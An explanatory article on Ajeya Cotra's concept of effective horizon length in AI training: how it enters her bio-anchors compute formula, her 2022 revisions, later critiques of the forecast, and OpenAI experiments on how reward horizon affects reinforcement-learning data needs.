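# Effective horizon length in AI training, and whether AI trained over short horizons can be transformative

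## What is effective horizon length?

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience a machine-learning system must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change to it made it better or worse. Ajeya Cotra (2020) used the idea in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that reshapes the economy. The estimated computation is directly proportional to the horizon length. Every value from one second to several years seemed plausible to her, and she called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

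Her median date for such a system, 2050, now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found she underestimated how fast effective compute (spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms combined) would grow. Horizon length still matters, though, because a system that can learn the most important abilities only from results that arrive after months or years may cost enormously more to train than one that can learn them from feedback within seconds.

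Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantified this as growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of twenty-five. The definition concerns only the AI's effects, so the system could have any internal design and need not match people at everything. For her estimate, Cotra assumed a single trained model that would cause this acceleration if it were copied many times and put to work everywhere. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, uses a looser definition, AI powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future", and focuses on systems that could automate the work of advancing science and technology.

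### Training as a series of small changes

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts with random parameters, then repeatedly runs the network on some data, scores the output, and shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction seems to improve the score. In a simplified version of this step, an engineer would change one parameter a little, watch how the system performs, and keep or reverse the change. Real training software instead calculates which direction should help for all the parameters at once. But it estimates that direction from the data at hand, so, as in the engineer's trial, the data must contain enough evidence to distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one. Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

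How often a model gets feedback depends on the kind of training. A language model that learns to predict text gets a score for every word, because the document contains the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It takes actions, a number called the reward measures how well they worked, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. One complete attempt, from start to final reward, is called an episode. Rewards are often scarce. Princeton's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* explains that a system may take thousands of actions before it receives any informative feedback, so training must adjust many parameters using very little feedback.

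### The definition, and what lengthens the horizon

Cotra defines effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a "perturbation" (a small change of the kind just described) has improved or worsened its performance. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, quotes this definition in full. Cotra lists several factors that can lengthen the horizon.

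True feedback may be rare. A theorem-proving system might produce a hundred attempts for each one that a mathematician has time to check, and the other ninety-nine contribute no evidence. Engineers often respond by using a proxy, a substitute score that is easier to obtain, such as a second model's prediction of the mathematician's verdict. Proxies can be noisy or biased. Collecting more data averages out the noise but not the bias, and correcting the bias requires some of the rare true feedback.

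Consequences can also be slow. A bank learns whether a loan was a good idea when the borrower repays or defaults, years later. Consequences can depend on luck, so a sound decision may turn out badly and a poor one well. Some inputs are rare but very important. A driving system seldom encounters a child running into the road, so a change that makes it worse only in that situation will look harmless on nearly all the data.

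Effective horizon length varies enormously between tasks. In next-word prediction, the model gets a score for each word, and a person reads three or four words a second. A model that plays the strategy game StarCraft and learns only at the end whether it won gets one data point per ten-minute game, as Cotra told Filan. She also gave the examples of working on a hard textbook problem for an hour before looking up the answer, and of an animal's whole life, with reproduction as the only result. Running a company is near the long end of this range, since it can take years to learn whether a strategy worked. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares it with balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback comes in under a second, and estimates that the two horizons differ by up to eight orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred million.

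### Shorter than the task, or longer

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the job itself. Cotra considered a model that handles customer service calls. A cautious estimate would set its horizon at the length of a call, a few minutes, but she thought the true figure was much shorter. Much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and the horizon for that is closer to a single word. The right reply to a customer's remark also often depends on little more than the remark itself, so a reviewer can judge it without waiting for the call to end. The same is probably true of running a company. Epoch's researcher pointed out, in reply to a reader, that someone learning to run one gets much of the relevant feedback in far less time than months or years.

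Most tasks mix timescales in this way. StarCraft demands reflexes continuously, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole of it. A language model needs grammar in every phrase, while a character's description has to stay consistent across an entire novel. So the words "on average" in the definition do a lot of work. Cotra offers a toy example: a simulated body has to learn how to move, which is intricate but gives feedback at every step, and also has to learn to go left, which pays off only after 10,000 steps. If the intricate part takes N data points and the slow part takes M, the average horizon in steps is something like

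(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

With a million quick data points and a hundred slow ones, this comes to about two. She was unsure how well the toy example represents real training, but she thought OpenAI's system for the team game Dota might be an example. A typical game lasts about twenty minutes, but the system learned to play well with a horizon of about two, largely because its superb fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

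The effective horizon can also be longer than the task, because one noisy result is weak evidence of whether a change to the model helped. Suppose a change raises a StarCraft model's chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent. The standard error of its win rate over n games is about 0.5/√n, so it takes 10,000 games for the 0.01 gain to be twice the standard error. At ten minutes each, that is about ten weeks of play.

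Cotra's statements differ on whether those ten weeks belong in the horizon. Her written definition includes luck and scarce feedback, so it seems to count them. But when Filan asked how the idea related to noise in the training signal, she took a narrower view, that the horizon is how long the system must act in series before there is any result to see. If a model that labels images is told only half the time, at random, whether it was right, it will need more images, but computers can process them all in parallel. Making a pot of coffee is the opposite case. The result is clear, but someone has to walk to the kitchen and wait for the coffee before seeing it.

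Filan then asked her why this mattered if the aim was only to estimate total computation. She replied that she was willing to assume the noise in future tasks would resemble the noise in the existing tasks from which she had derived her data requirements, but she would not assume the same of horizons, because researchers kept moving to longer ones. On the narrower reading, the StarCraft horizon is ten minutes, and the 10,000 games fall under a separate term, the number of samples. Including the games in the horizon as well would count the noise twice.

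### The trouble with the units

One reader of the draft complained that the definition gives an amount of data, while the formula for training computation needs a time per sample. The formula multiplies three things:

(FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons) = training FLOP.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. In an example that the research organisation Epoch AI quotes in its visual guide to Cotra's framework, a person reads three or four words in a second. A computer that processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second therefore covers about a thousand subjective seconds in each actual second.

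This partly answers the complaint, because words convert into seconds at a fixed reading speed. The rest of the answer is to define a "sample" as the data that yields one verdict. A sample is then a word in text prediction and a game in StarCraft. Epoch AI suggests that for a model that judges whether a sentence is true or false, a sample might be the length of the sentence. Under this definition, data per verdict and subjective seconds per sample are the same quantity in different units.

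The repair assumes that the data have a human pace, which the same reader called a leap of faith. The pace is easy to measure for ordinary prose, but much less clear for a string of DNA letters or a page of mathematics that takes a minute to read and a day to understand. The formula also assumes, though the units don't guarantee it, that longer samples leave the number of samples unchanged, so that training compute grows in proportion to the horizon.

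Readers also disagreed about what a horizon is a property of. One held that it belongs to the task, so "the horizon length of GPT-3" (an OpenAI language model of 2020) makes no sense. Another took it to be the seconds of experience per sample in a particular training run. The second view has some merit, because engineers can train for one task in several ways. Epoch notes that language models first learn to predict single words and then go through reinforcement learning on human ratings, a phase whose horizon is arguably longer. It is safest to treat the horizon as a property of a training problem, meaning a task together with the feedback that engineers supply for it.

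### Other things called a horizon

Three other quantities share the name. The reward horizon is how far ahead a training algorithm counts rewards when it credits an action; engineers set it through a discount rate, which shrinks the weight of later rewards. The task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a finished model completes at a stated success rate. And people speak of the horizon of a system's goals, meaning how far in the future the outcomes lie that its behaviour steers towards. For one customer-service model, with invented figures, the four could look like this:

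| Quantity | What it describes | Customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon length | The training problem | 10 seconds: a reviewer can judge each reply |
| Reward horizon | The training algorithm | 5 minutes: engineers count ratings up to the end of the call |
| Task time horizon | The finished model's ability | 1 hour: it completes half the tasks that take a skilled clerk an hour |
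| Reach of goals | What the finished model pursues | Anything from the present reply to next year's contract renewal |

Writers, including Cotra, switch between these meanings. She told Filan that horizons were growing, citing discount rates that covered about seven seconds for Atari games in 2015 and five to ten minutes for Dota and StarCraft in 2020. Those are reward horizons, and they do not match the two minutes her report gives for Dota. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 paper, uses "horizon length" to mean the number of steps an agent takes.

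The task time horizon causes the most confusion because it is now the best known. It comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR (2026) has had to explain that the figure measures how much serial human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently. The AI Futures Project uses Cotra's concept to explain why models have done badly on long tasks: companies train mostly on short ones, which are cheap and easy to grade. This explanation is a guess that effective horizon length in training affects the task time horizon, and the group acknowledges that its own notion of a horizon differs from Cotra's. The two quantities can differ greatly. By the group's rough estimate, perhaps 90 percent of training went to next-word prediction, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, completed coding tasks that take people fifteen minutes about four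 times in five.

A system is myopic if its training rewards it by a near-term measure and gives it no signal from later consequences. Cotra compares this to small children, who mostly seek adults' approval in the moment, although the adults can approve of homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later. A myopic system can still have a long effective horizon by Cotra's written definition. For example, an advertising system may get its entire reward at each click, yet need about four million page views to show that a change raised the click rate from 1 percent to 1.01 percent.

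## How much does horizon length change an estimate of training compute?

In Cotra's formula, a horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive. With symbols for its parts, the formula is

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α).

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α (alpha) are constants, and K × P^α is the number of samples needed to train the model. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes H as a multiplier on a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how training requirements grow with model size. Cotra assumes that the compute used in real training also scales in proportion to H.

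### Where the numbers come from

Cotra began with the human brain, which by her central estimate performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She expected a network built with 2020 designs to need somewhat more, so she centred F on 10¹⁶.

To get from F to P, she estimated how often a network uses each parameter. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (each time it processes an input). She thought 0.1 to 10 passes a second would be enough. Her rough guides were that synapses in the brain fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak and read a few words a second, and human reactions take about a quarter of a second, or a tenth for a fighter pilot. Together, the two ranges allow anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on a distribution centred on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, because she expected engineers to limit parameters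 so that training would need less data.

To estimate the data needed, Cotra used an α of about 0.8, based largely on a 2020 study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues, and a K of about 1,700. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many samples. If Cotra underestimated the size of the brain and the model has to be ten times bigger, each subjective second takes ten times as much compute and training takes 6.3 times as many seconds, so total compute rises 63-fold.

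For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. One reader of the report quoted a much lower median from it, 22 trillion samples (2.2 × 10¹³). The table gives the training compute for both figures.

| Effective horizon length | FLOP with 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples | FLOP with 2.2 × 10¹³ samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10³² |
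| 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 7 × 10³⁶ |

Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year raises the estimate of training compute by a factor of thirty million, while the choice of sample count changes it by a factor of thirty. For comparison, DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft system, more compute than any other training run of 2019.

Cotra also applied the formula to a much smaller model, one that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which put the model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at the price she assumed for 2020. She found it unsurprising that nobody had spent that much on a video-game learner. If one second of play were enough to judge each attempt, the estimate would fall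 to about $55,000.

### The short, medium and long cases

Cotra divided the plausible range of H into three cases, each spanning a factor of a thousand, and treated every order of magnitude within a case as equally likely.

| Case | Range of H | Middle value | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
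| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |

The bottom of the range is close to the quickest problems that engineers already train on, such as next-word prediction. The top is longer than a person in prehistoric conditions needed to grow up and have children. Epoch AI swaps two of the probabilities, giving the short case 15 percent and the long case 20 percent, and lists their medians as 10³² and 10³⁷. Those figures may come from a different draft. The table uses the figures from Cotra's own text.

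The remaining 35 percent went to other ways of estimating the computation. She gave 5 percent to the amount a brain performs between birth and age 32, 10 percent to an estimate based on the size of the human genome, and 10 percent to the amount that all animal brains performed over all of evolution. The last 10 percent covered the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

She gave the medium case the most weight because of how far she thought engineers could shorten a long horizon. She thought a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that the obvious way to train that ability would have a horizon of months or years. She found it highly plausible that clever training methods could shorten this by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, which would put it in the medium range. Reaching the short range would require shortening it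 by a factor of a hundred thousand or a million.

Her medians fall between the two columns of the worked example. At middle horizons of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year, 22 trillion samples would give 7 × 10³⁰, 7 × 10³³ and 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and the larger sample count would give thirty times as much. Her method probably explains the mismatch. She gave F, P, K and α each a probability distribution, and the median of the combined distribution need not equal the result of multiplying the central values. She also ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's were enough, someone would already have built a transformative model. This removed about a tenth of the short-horizon distribution and barely changed the others.

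A reader of Epoch's article, working from memory, broke down the overall median estimate of about 10³⁵ FLOP as roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, times 10⁵ seconds per sample, times 10¹⁴ samples. A horizon of 10⁵ seconds is a little over a day.

### When a task mixes fast and slow skills

H is an average over fast and slow skills, so it depends on how much of the data the slow skills need. Cotra had heard several opinions about this.

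Some researchers expected nearly all the training compute to go toward learning to predict what comes next. They reasoned that a model that does this well picks up concepts it can reuse elsewhere, so skills with longer horizons would need very little extra training, and H would stay close to its value for next-word prediction.

Others expected at least one slow skill, most likely the ability to master a complex new subject over months, to need its own sizeable share of the data. If a fraction p of the samples have a horizon of length L, the average horizon is at least p × L. For example, if one percent of samples have a horizon of a year, the average is more than three and a half days, however short the other horizons are.

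Cotra's third model is a compromise in which slower skills need steadily less data. A fraction q of the samples goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to billion-second skills, which get whatever is left. The average horizon is extremely sensitive to q. It is 15 minutes at q = 0.8 and 4.4 years at q = 0.2. Each step multiplies the horizon by 10 and the remaining data by (1 − q), so the slow skills dominate the average when q is below 0.9. At q = 0.9 every step contributes about equally, and the average is about nine seconds.

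Cotra began her research leaning towards the view that slow skills dominate and finished it very uncertain. She thought people's different intuitions on this point explained much of their disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

Cotra saw the size of the genome as one reason to think the slow skills might need little data. Evolution selects over whole generations, yet the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Suppose a model needed one five-year sample for each of those 750 million bytes, and its other 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples took a second each. The average horizon would then be about three minutes, which is still in the short case. Cotra's genome-based estimate, with a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP, partly reflects this idea. She was still somewhat sceptical. If so few long samples were enough, the video-game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and she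 thought attempts to build such models should have succeeded by then.

### What a long-horizon training run would involve

Cotra describes one way to train with a horizon of years, in which many copies of a model are placed together in rich simulated worlds. The copies compete and cooperate for rewards over episodes that last several subjective years, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most over a whole episode. The aim is to recreate the pressures that may have made human ancestors intelligent, when those better at winning allies and outwitting enemies left more descendants. A simpler version would give the model ordinary tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing a novel, with feedback only after subjective years of work.

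Such a run would have to go faster than human speed. Cotra imagined a few subjective years passing in a few hours, which is several thousand times faster than human speed and requires thousands of forward passes a second instead of a handful. People could take part in only a tiny fraction of the training, because years of the model's subjective time would pass before they answered.

It would also need 650 trillion subjective years of experience, because each of its 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples would last a year. By comparison, AlphaStar trained on about 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

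### From computation to years

Cotra expected the amount of computation that developers could afford to grow exponentially. On that assumption, a tenfold rise in the requirement delays the forecast by a fixed number of years. Epoch AI lists her assumptions for the period after 2025. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. Taking 2.5 years for the algorithms, that makes

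1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year,

or growth of about 2.5 times a year in effective compute. A thousandfold increase in H then costs log(1,000)/log(2.5), or just under eight years. Cotra also put a ceiling on spending, at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Once spending reaches it, only cheaper chips and better algorithms help, and growth drops to about 1.7 times a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if H is 1,000 times longer | Delay if H is 1,000,000 times longer |
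|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 12 years | 25 years |
| 2.5 times | 8 years | 15 years |
| 3.6 times | 5 years | 11 years |
| 10.7 times | 3 years | 6 years |

Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, the middle of the short case and the middle of the long case are roughly 15 to 25 years apart. This conversion is rough because she also expected chip prices to stop falling eventually and capped how much she assumed algorithms could improve. But it suggests that H accounts for a good part of the spread in her forecast. Epoch AI summarizes that forecast as a 10 percent chance by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052, and less than a 90 percent chance by 2100.

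The last two rows come from Astral Codex Ten's review. According to the review, Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Her figure is higher than 2.5, probably because she thought spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then slow down.

### The 2022 revisions

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that announced the report, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". Two of the inputs changed in 2022.

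The first change raised α from 0.8 to about 1. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in a study known as Chinchilla after the model they trained, found that the best way to use a fixed amount of compute is to increase data in direct proportion to parameters, with roughly 20 words or word fragments of text per parameter. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would then need about 6 × 10¹⁵ samples, nine times the earlier figure. At growth of 2.5 times a year, a ninefold increase takes about two and a half years.

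Cotra took the result to mean that training would probably need more data. Some of her readers thought this was backwards, because the older recipe still works as well as it did and finding a more efficient one can't increase the compute needed to reach the goal. They are right if the goal is a certain level of ability, since a smaller model trained on more data can reach it with less compute. But Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparing it with the brain, and a model of that size does need more data under the new recipe. One reader argued that the brain is a poor guide to model size. A person can't double the amount of experience in a lifetime, so evolution may have compensated with a bigger brain than an artificial network would need.

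The change also mattered less than it seems, because Cotra had already given substantial weight to an α of 1 or more. The true uncertainty about α may be much larger. A reader of Epoch's article thought its argument allowed any value from 0.3 to 1.6. If the scaling law has to fit models of about 10¹¹ parameters, close to the size of the largest in 2020, the data requirements for Cotra's model at those two values differ by a factor of about 30,000. That is more than the range covered by one of her horizon cases.

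The second and more important change was to H. Short horizons now seemed much more plausible to Cotra. She also gave explicit weight to a horizon of about one second, the value for a plain language model, whereas her earlier short case had been centred on 32 seconds. She moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent.

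She shortened the horizon because she changed her mind about what work the model had to do. In 2020 she had imagined a system capable of nearly everything a remote worker can do, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the faster progress that followed would soon produce systems able to do the rest. Much of AI research is programming, which offers plenty of data and quick feedback, so a model could be trained to do it over a shorter horizon. In those two years she had seen little evidence that it would take less compute than she had estimated to train a model that learns new skills as efficiently as a person. Her revision therefore depends on whether automating AI research would speed up progress as much as she expected.

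Her date also moved for other reasons. An easier job probably needs a smaller model, and she concluded that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. By the same conversion, that correction shifts the date by about two and a half years, while a full move from the middle of the medium-horizon case to the middle of the short-horizon case would shift it by about eight.

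### What the forecast got wrong

Early critics argued that the forecast put transformative AI too late. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* assigned new weights to Cotra's cases and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for its arrival. Its author warned against reading much into the exact weights, which also had to account for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out.

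In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model that allowed AI to speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data that Epoch had collected since 2020. Astral Codex Ten uses his results to explain where Cotra went wrong. Her predictions for spending and the price of computation were close. Leaving out the growing length of training runs was a smaller error. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent, a yearly tripling. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

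Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation a network needed to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that the requirement halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because nobody could yet measure improvement on that goal directly. But even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. According to the review, this was because AlexNet's performance had become an easy target, where researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while there was still much to gain at the frontier. Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

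Effective compute that grows 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 is about 700 times larger after six years. In Cotra's model, this growth error brings the arrival date forward by nearly as much as moving from the medium-horizon case to the short one. An early arrival date would therefore be weak evidence about H by itself, because fast algorithmic progress and a short horizon have the same effect on the date. Algorithmic progress can be identified as the main mistake because Epoch measured it separately. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the horizon that a transformative system needs.

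Astral Codex Ten argues that H hardly mattered to Cotra's forecast. Her highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so keeping only the case with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. That is true of the median, but only because she spread her probability over both shorter and longer horizons. Someone confident in either the short or the long case would have got a very different date. The review's better argument is that when effective compute grows tenfold every year, a thousandfold error in H moves the date by only three years.

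The review is less convincing about which horizon was right. It rules out Cotra's short-horizon case, in which H is a matter of seconds, because METR's measurements show that AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer, and these systems have not yet been transformative. But METR measures the task time horizon, not Cotra's H. A model that trained mostly on next-word prediction and can do hours of skilled work is not evidence against the short-horizon case. If anything, it suggests that training with short horizons produces more capable models than Cotra assumed in 2020.

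## Does the data needed grow in proportion to the horizon?

In her formula, Cotra assumed that a task with a horizon ten times longer takes ten times as much data to learn. The most direct test of this assumption is still an experiment from OpenAI. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained small networks to read handwritten digits and varied how far ahead the training algorithm counted rewards. The data needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Doubling the horizon therefore roughly doubles the data only when the horizon is so long that the fixed amount is negligible.

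### Why counting later rewards adds noise

The reward horizon depends on the discount rate, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. In a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely if high reward follows it, the credit for an action at step t is

r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + … − baseline.

Here r(t) is the reward at step t. The baseline is the average of the whole sum, and a second network learns to predict this average.

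In the digit task, the system sees an image, names the digit, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next image is random, so an answer doesn't affect later rewards. If the algorithm credits an answer with later rewards, it may make a wrong answer more likely because the next few answers happened to be right.

The baseline soon absorbs the average of these later rewards, but their random ups and downs remain. Because the rewards are independent, their variances add. A reward k steps later has a weight of γ^k, so it contributes γ^(2k) times the variance of a single reward. The total added variance, in units of one reward's variance, is

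γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²).

Hilton and colleagues describe the discount rate by a horizon h, measured in steps, with γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). This makes the average delay of the counted rewards the same as if the algorithm counted exactly h rewards equally. At h = 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992. Since γ also equals (h − 1)/(h + 1), the added variance becomes

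γ²/(1 − γ²) = (h − 1)²/(4h) = (h + 1/h − 2)/4.

The 1/h term soon becomes negligible, after which this noise grows linearly with h. Training also has noise that is present at any horizon, because each batch contains only a sample of the possible images and answers. The total variance of the gradient (the direction in which training shifts the parameters) is therefore roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h, which is an affine function, a + b·h.

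Each update averages over a batch, and a batch three times as large has a third of the variance. So if a longer horizon triples the variance, tripling the batch exactly cancels the increase, and training takes the same number of updates but three times as much data. The data needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore also be affine in h. The two constants depend on the network and the target accuracy, because both kinds of noise change during training.

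Hilton and colleagues offer this as a proof sketch. It covers the simplest policy gradient method, while their experiment used a more complex related method.

### The digit-labelling experiment

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers tried ten values of h between 1 and 256, and networks from about 62,000 to 32 million parameters. Each run lasted about 34 million answers. They counted how many answers it took to reach 99 percent accuracy on the training images, repeated the runs with 20 random starts, and averaged the middle 16 results.

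The counts closely followed an affine function of h, but less so for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the system needed less data as h rose, contrary to the prediction. The researchers suspected that their settings caused this, perhaps the schedule for the size of each update, or a rescaling of the rewards that weakened other parts of the training objective. They had also found that longer horizons needed larger batches at the start of training. They made the smallest batch proportional to the square root of h, but later thought an affine rule would have made more sense.

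The researchers' fitted constants also show how large the effect was. For any horizon h, the constants give the compute budget at which a given network size is the best choice. This budget differs from the data needed for 99 percent accuracy, but it should change with h in much the same way. The table gives the budget for a network of 500,000 parameters.

| Horizon h, in steps | Added noise, in multiples of one reward's variance | Training compute relative to h = 1 |
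|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 31.5 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 63.5 | 4.0 |

A horizon 256 times longer raised the budget only fourfold. The line 1.3 + 0.01h roughly fits the last column, so in this task the fixed part is larger than the part that grows with h until h reaches about 130. The increase also depends on the size of the network, and is about 2.5-fold for 100,000 parameters and nearly fivefold for 900,000. These figures are rough, since Hilton and colleagues warn against conclusions that depend on the exact values of their constants.

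Hilton and colleagues varied the reward horizon, which is different from Cotra's effective horizon length. They interpret data requirements as proportional to the effective horizon by definition. On that reading, making the reward horizon 256 times longer made the effective horizon about four times longer. The result then doesn't contradict the formula, but the formula is hard to use because nobody can measure a task's effective horizon in advance. A forecaster has to estimate it from something observable, such as the delay before results arrive, and the experiment suggests that the effective horizon needn't be proportional to that delay.

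### Linear or sub-linear?

If the data needed is an affine function of the horizon, it can look proportional to the horizon over some ranges and not others. Suppose training needs 100 + h units of data, where h is the horizon and the balance between the constant and the horizon term is about the same as in the digit task.

| Horizon h | Cost, 100 + h | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
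| 10 | 110 | 9 percent |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Under this formula, the data needed hardly changes between the first two horizons but grows almost in proportion to the horizon between the last two, so testing only one of these pairs would be misleading. Cotra's horizons run from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion, so the proportional part should account for most of the data at the top of her range unless the fixed part is enormous.

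The fixed part could still distort an estimate that starts from a short horizon. A forecaster who measures the data needed at h = 1 and multiplies by 10,000 gets about a million, a hundred times the true figure of 10,100, because she has multiplied the fixed part along with the rest. Cotra did something similar when she took her data requirements mainly from language models, which get feedback on every word, and multiplied them by H. If the fixed part were as large relative to the rest for those models as it is in the digit task, her long-horizon estimates would be about a hundred times too high. With effective compute growing 2.5 times a year, that would make her dates about five years too late.

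But there is no good reason to expect the same balance in other tasks. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part is negligible in any realistic tasks. It is also unclear how large the fixed part is in the tasks that matter for transformative AI.

### The coefficient and the exponent

The main purpose of the research was to find scaling laws for reinforcement learning. Scores in games make this difficult. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, getting from 5 or 10 points to 15 or 20 takes little extra skill, so the score doesn't rise smoothly with training. Hilton and colleagues instead rated each system by the least compute with which any network in the same family could reach its score. With this measure, the best network size for a compute budget C followed a power law,

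best size = k × C^p.

Changing the coefficient k multiplies the training requirement by the same factor at every budget, while changing the exponent p has an effect that grows as networks get larger.

Hilton and colleagues concluded that the horizon mostly changes the coefficient. This matters for Cotra's method, which extrapolates relationships measured on small networks to networks with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If a longer horizon changed the exponent, a single multiplier such as H could not represent its effect.

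The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the affine result. Between h = 1 and h = 256 the coefficient fell by a factor of 16, but the exponent also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66. The researchers attribute at least part of the drop in the exponent to a measurement problem. At long horizons, their larger networks had not trained long enough to become the best choice, so the exponents there were extrapolations and probably too low. This explanation is plausible, but the conclusion depends heavily on it. Taken at face value, the two exponents imply that data requirements grow much faster with network size at the longer horizon. From a million to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the difference would multiply the data requirement by about two hundred, in addition to the effect of the coefficient.

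Their other experiments somewhat support the idea that the coefficient varies most. They trained systems on three simple video games and on a one-against-one version of Dota 2. The exponent for Dota 2 was 0.76, close to the 0.80 for digits at h = 1, yet a network of the same size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. For comparison, earlier research on models that predict text or images found a roughly 20-fold gap between small images and language.

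Hilton and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon may explain part of the gap, since an action in Dota 2 can pay off much later, while the reward for labelling a digit comes at once. The delay is unlikely to explain all of it. If the rough line from the digit task held for Dota 2, a 2,000-fold increase would require a horizon of about 200,000 steps, or more than 150 decisions a second in a twenty-minute game. The data needed may rise more steeply with the horizon in Dota 2 than in digit labelling. The two tasks also differ in many other ways, any of which could make Dota 2 slower to learn.

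### What the digit task leaves out

The long horizon in this experiment was artificial. The reward for each answer arrived immediately, but the algorithm mixed it with rewards that had nothing to do with the answer. Setting γ to zero would have removed the need for extra data. That wouldn't work for a bank that makes loans, because the bank has to wait to find out whether a loan is repaid. The experiment therefore measures how much extra data is needed when irrelevant rewards are counted, which is only part of why long-horizon tasks need more data.

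The formula also assumes that steps are independent, but in most tasks an action changes the situations that follow. A poor opening in a strategy game affects every later decision, so the later rewards contain information about the opening as well as noise. The total variance is then no longer the simple sum of each step's variance, and later steps could add more or less noise than the formula predicts.

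The digit experiments also didn't involve exploration, the search for actions that earn any reward at all. A system that guesses digits at random is right about one time in ten, so it gets useful feedback from the start, while one that has to carry out a hundred steps correctly before its first reward might never get one. The digit rewards were also frequent and accurate, whereas under Cotra's written definition, rare and noisy feedback lengthens the horizon. Hilton and colleagues say these factors could also affect the exponent if they change during training.

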